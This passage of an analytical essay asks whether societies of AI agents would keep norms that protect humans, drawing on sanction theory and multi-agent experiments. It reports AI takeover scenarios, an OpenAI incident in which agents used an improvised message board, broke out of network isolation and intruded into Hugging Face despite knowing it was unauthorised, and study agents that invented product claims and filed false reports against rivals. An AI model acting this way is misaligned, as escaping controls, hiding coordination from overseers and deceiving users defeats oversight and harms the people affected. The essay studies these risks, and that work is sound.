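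Christiano's claim is also modest. It is only about whether an AI that had taken control would keep people alive, and he still gives about a 50% chance that such a takeover would kill billions. A tiny amount of concern might save humanity if sparing people required almost no sacrifice. But a millionth of ten hours is less than a twentieth of a second, so that much concern would not help the researcher who joins the computing pool.

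The existing experiments don't settle the dispute. Language models start with some restraint towards humans, as Christiano would expect. But most of Chen's agents stopped giving more to the poorer of two strangers once they had a history with other agents, which lends some support to Soares's worry that kindness will not last.

### Humans as members who can sanction

Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, starts from a theory in which norms do not require kindness. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell set it out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. To maintain norms, a group needs a shared way of classifying behaviour as punishable or not, which may be a court or just gossip. It also needs ordinary members who punish accordingly, for example through criticism or exclusion, even when they are not the victims. If members can predict what others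 will punish, they avoid it out of self-interest.

Because the theory assumes only self-interest, it could apply to machines as well as people. In a group of both, humans would help decide what counts as mistreatment and could punish agents for it.

The essay gives several possible reasons why anyone would bother to punish on someone else's behalf. People may have an inborn taste for punishing wrongdoers. Punishing may itself be a norm, so those who fail to punish are themselves punished. Or members may punish to show that they still support the system and so keep it from collapsing. Software has no taste for punishing unless its designers add one, as Vinitsky and colleagues did with an extra reward. The other two reasons could apply to any agent that calculates its interests.

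Sanctions also work only if the agent understands them. The essay defines normative competence as the ability to detect a sanction, work out which behaviour caused it and adjust. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a newcomer that joined two established agents to discuss difficult exam questions. The group had a hidden norm, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer broke it, the others answered "No response." and withheld their reasoning. Following the norm therefore improved the newcomer's answers.

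A newcomer that could remember only the last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the norms, even when it ran on a leading model. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component that inferred the norm and edited the newcomer's messages to fit. This helped considerably, but the results varied with the type of norm and the model.

The newcomers also copied habits that nobody enforced. In one test, the norm required only one symbol, but the established agents also used another symbol and two odd words. One newcomer concluded that all four were compulsory. Versions that paid attention to sanctions copied less, but the problem persisted even when the researchers penalised unnecessary copying. An agent that learned norms this way from a company's other agents might pick up both their rule against lying to customers and their habit of ignoring complaints.

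People often sanction others through silence or avoidance, and the newcomer had to interpret roughly the same signals. On this evidence, a person who stopped dealing with a rude agent might teach it nothing. Clear objections would probably work better, but the experiment deliberately excluded them because following a stated rule would have tested obedience instead.

A sanction must also reach the right agent. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, calls for systems to register and identify autonomous agents. Without such a system, a person harmed by one of a thousand identical copies may be unable to identify which one to complain about.

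### If humans could no longer enforce the norm

*A theory of appropriateness*, by Leibo and colleagues, assumes that humans are always the ultimate judges of whether an AI's behaviour is appropriate. This assumption fits a chatbot whose users can complain about it, but in an agent society, other agents might be the only ones to see most behaviour.

Without human enforcement, the norm would survive only if other agents penalised mistreatment often enough. Suppose an agent gains 2 by mistreating a person and loses 10 if anyone penalises it. If people penalise 15% of cases and other agents penalise another 10%, the expected penalty is 2.5, which exceeds the gain. If people stop, the expected penalty falls to 1, which is less than the gain. The other agents would then have to penalise more than 20% of cases to sustain the norm.

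If each punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.5, a self-interested agent will punish mistreatment only when ignoring it would lower its payoff by more. People could arrange this at first by penalising agents that ignore mistreatment. Once people had lost the power to do so, the agents would have to penalise one another for ignoring it.

A system of norms that protects humans is possible in theory. In Masuda's model, groups that judge all behaviour by a single standard keep treating outsiders well. But according to Wynn and colleagues, group enforcement can stabilise almost any rule, so a rule that left humans out could be just as stable. The agents would also save resources if they all stopped protecting humans at once. Under Hadfield's theory, people therefore have a strong reason to keep control of which behaviour is classified as punishable, so that agents keep punishing what people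 regard as mistreatment. The experiment by Wynn and colleagues does not test what happens when enforcement ends, because the established agents never stop enforcing their norm.

People can also fail to enforce a norm while they still have the power to. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

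An alternative to punishing violations is to make them impossible. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) calls this regimentation, as opposed to enforcement. A locked account protects its owner whatever agents think of the owner. But OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from the internet, and they found a way out. Regimentation is probably most useful as a second layer of protection, since it works only while agents can't get around the restrictions.

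### Written principles

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* distinguishes social norms, which depend on expected sanctions, from moral rules, which people follow out of conviction whatever others do. Developers who write principles for their models are trying to make consideration for humans a moral rule. An agent that fully adopted such a rule would refuse to harm a person even if every other agent approved and there was no risk of punishment.

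In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude not to help or collude with other AIs, including copies of itself, in unsafe behaviour. Under the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, instructions that reach a model through quoted text or tool output have no authority by default. The first rule covers an agent that joins in unsafe behaviour because its peers are doing it, even if nobody instructed it to. The second covers an agent that takes a peer's "GO" as permission when the message has no authority.

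In *Alignment is social*, a 2025 talk on AI alignment, Hadfield argues that static documents such as constitutions are insufficient because human societies depend on shared judgements that change over time. In a summary of the same title for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Hadfield suggests training models to justify their behaviour in ways that hold up in debate, and having human juries oversee what models do.

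Debate might help people who have no power, if agents had to offer reasons that those people could accept. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly suggests that agents could extend norms to new cases through contractualist reasoning, which asks what rules the people affected could agree to. However, an agent that is good at producing acceptable reasons may still act on different ones.

A defender of written principles can reply that a text could set only a few limits on how agents may treat people and leave matters such as forms of address and the order of a queue to local norms. Most of those limits require little local knowledge. Several agents in July recognised that nobody had authorised the intrusion and carried on anyway, so their problem was not an outdated rule. How firmly training ties behaviour to a principle may matter more than the principle's wording.

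Some indirect evidence suggests that written rules affect behaviour among agents. Claude agents committed almost no crimes in the simulated towns, where the prompt repeated the rules, and ChatGPT's instructions and software greatly reduced intrusions in OpenAI's later tests. Neither result shows whether an agent would follow a principle about outsiders while hundreds of peers urged it not to. A direct test would give the same model the same opportunity to harm an outsider, with and without pressure from peers.

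After the incident, OpenAI announced changes to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment audits. It also plans to monitor agents' written reasoning and tighten its network controls. Training was an obvious place to look for the cause, because the research model had trained while agents could already use an unintended message board.

OpenAI does not consider communication between agents a problem in itself, though it recognises the risk. Its changes apply to its own models, so in a society of agents from several developers, they would protect people from only some of the agents.

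### Training and policing a population

Another approach is to train or prompt a whole population to behave well. In Coins and Melting Pot, outsiders generally did better alongside prosocial agents, but the designers had included other players' rewards in those agents' goals.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied larger populations of language-model agents in three simulated settings. The agents compete to answer users' requests, share a fishery, or advertise products on social media. In the advertising setting, 16 to 64 agents earn a point for every vote from 64 users. Written norms, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid deceptive claims and discriminatory content. These norms protect outsiders, since the users have no part in enforcing them.

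Half of the agents in each population were good and half were bad. In one version, the researchers trained the good agents on sound advice and secure code, and the bad ones on harmful advice and insecure code. None of this material concerned advertising, chatbots or fishing. Despite instructions to follow the norms, the bad agents still broke them far more often, for example by inventing product claims and user endorsements.

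Narrow training can therefore change how agents treat outsiders in an unrelated setting. The evidence that these effects carry over is stronger for bad training than for good training, because the good agents served mainly as a comparison. The users were language models playing characters, and the study counted broken norms rather than harm to users.

Agents could also report one another for breaking the norms. Under the simplest system, any report permanently removed the accused agent. The bad agents filed false reports against their competitors, although nobody had trained them to. In the advertising and chatbot settings, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

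In the fishery, by contrast, most reports by the specially trained bad agents were accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. An agent that sells a product gains when any competitor is removed, honest or not, while an agent that fishes gains most from the removal of those that overfish, because they deplete the stock for everyone.

Self-interested agents have a reason to police a rule accurately when breaking it harms them, but norms that protect humans may not give them that reason. For example, a false advertisement mainly harms the user who believes it, so an agent gains as much by reporting an honest rival as a dishonest one.

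Ye and Steinhardt improved the system by keeping a record of each agent's reliability. An occasional mistake has little effect on an agent's standing, but the penalty for false reports grows with repetition. The best version removed good agents half as often as the simplest system while removing bad agents at the same rate, though no version did best in every setting.

The system can only penalise false reports, however, if it can tell which ones are false. Ye and Steinhardt used a language model to judge whether agents had broken the norms, and it agreed with a more expensive judge on 81 to 89% of agents. When it erred, it tended to miss violations. If those violations harmed humans, the humans would have to report them themselves, so they would need a way to make complaints that agents could not drown out with false ones.
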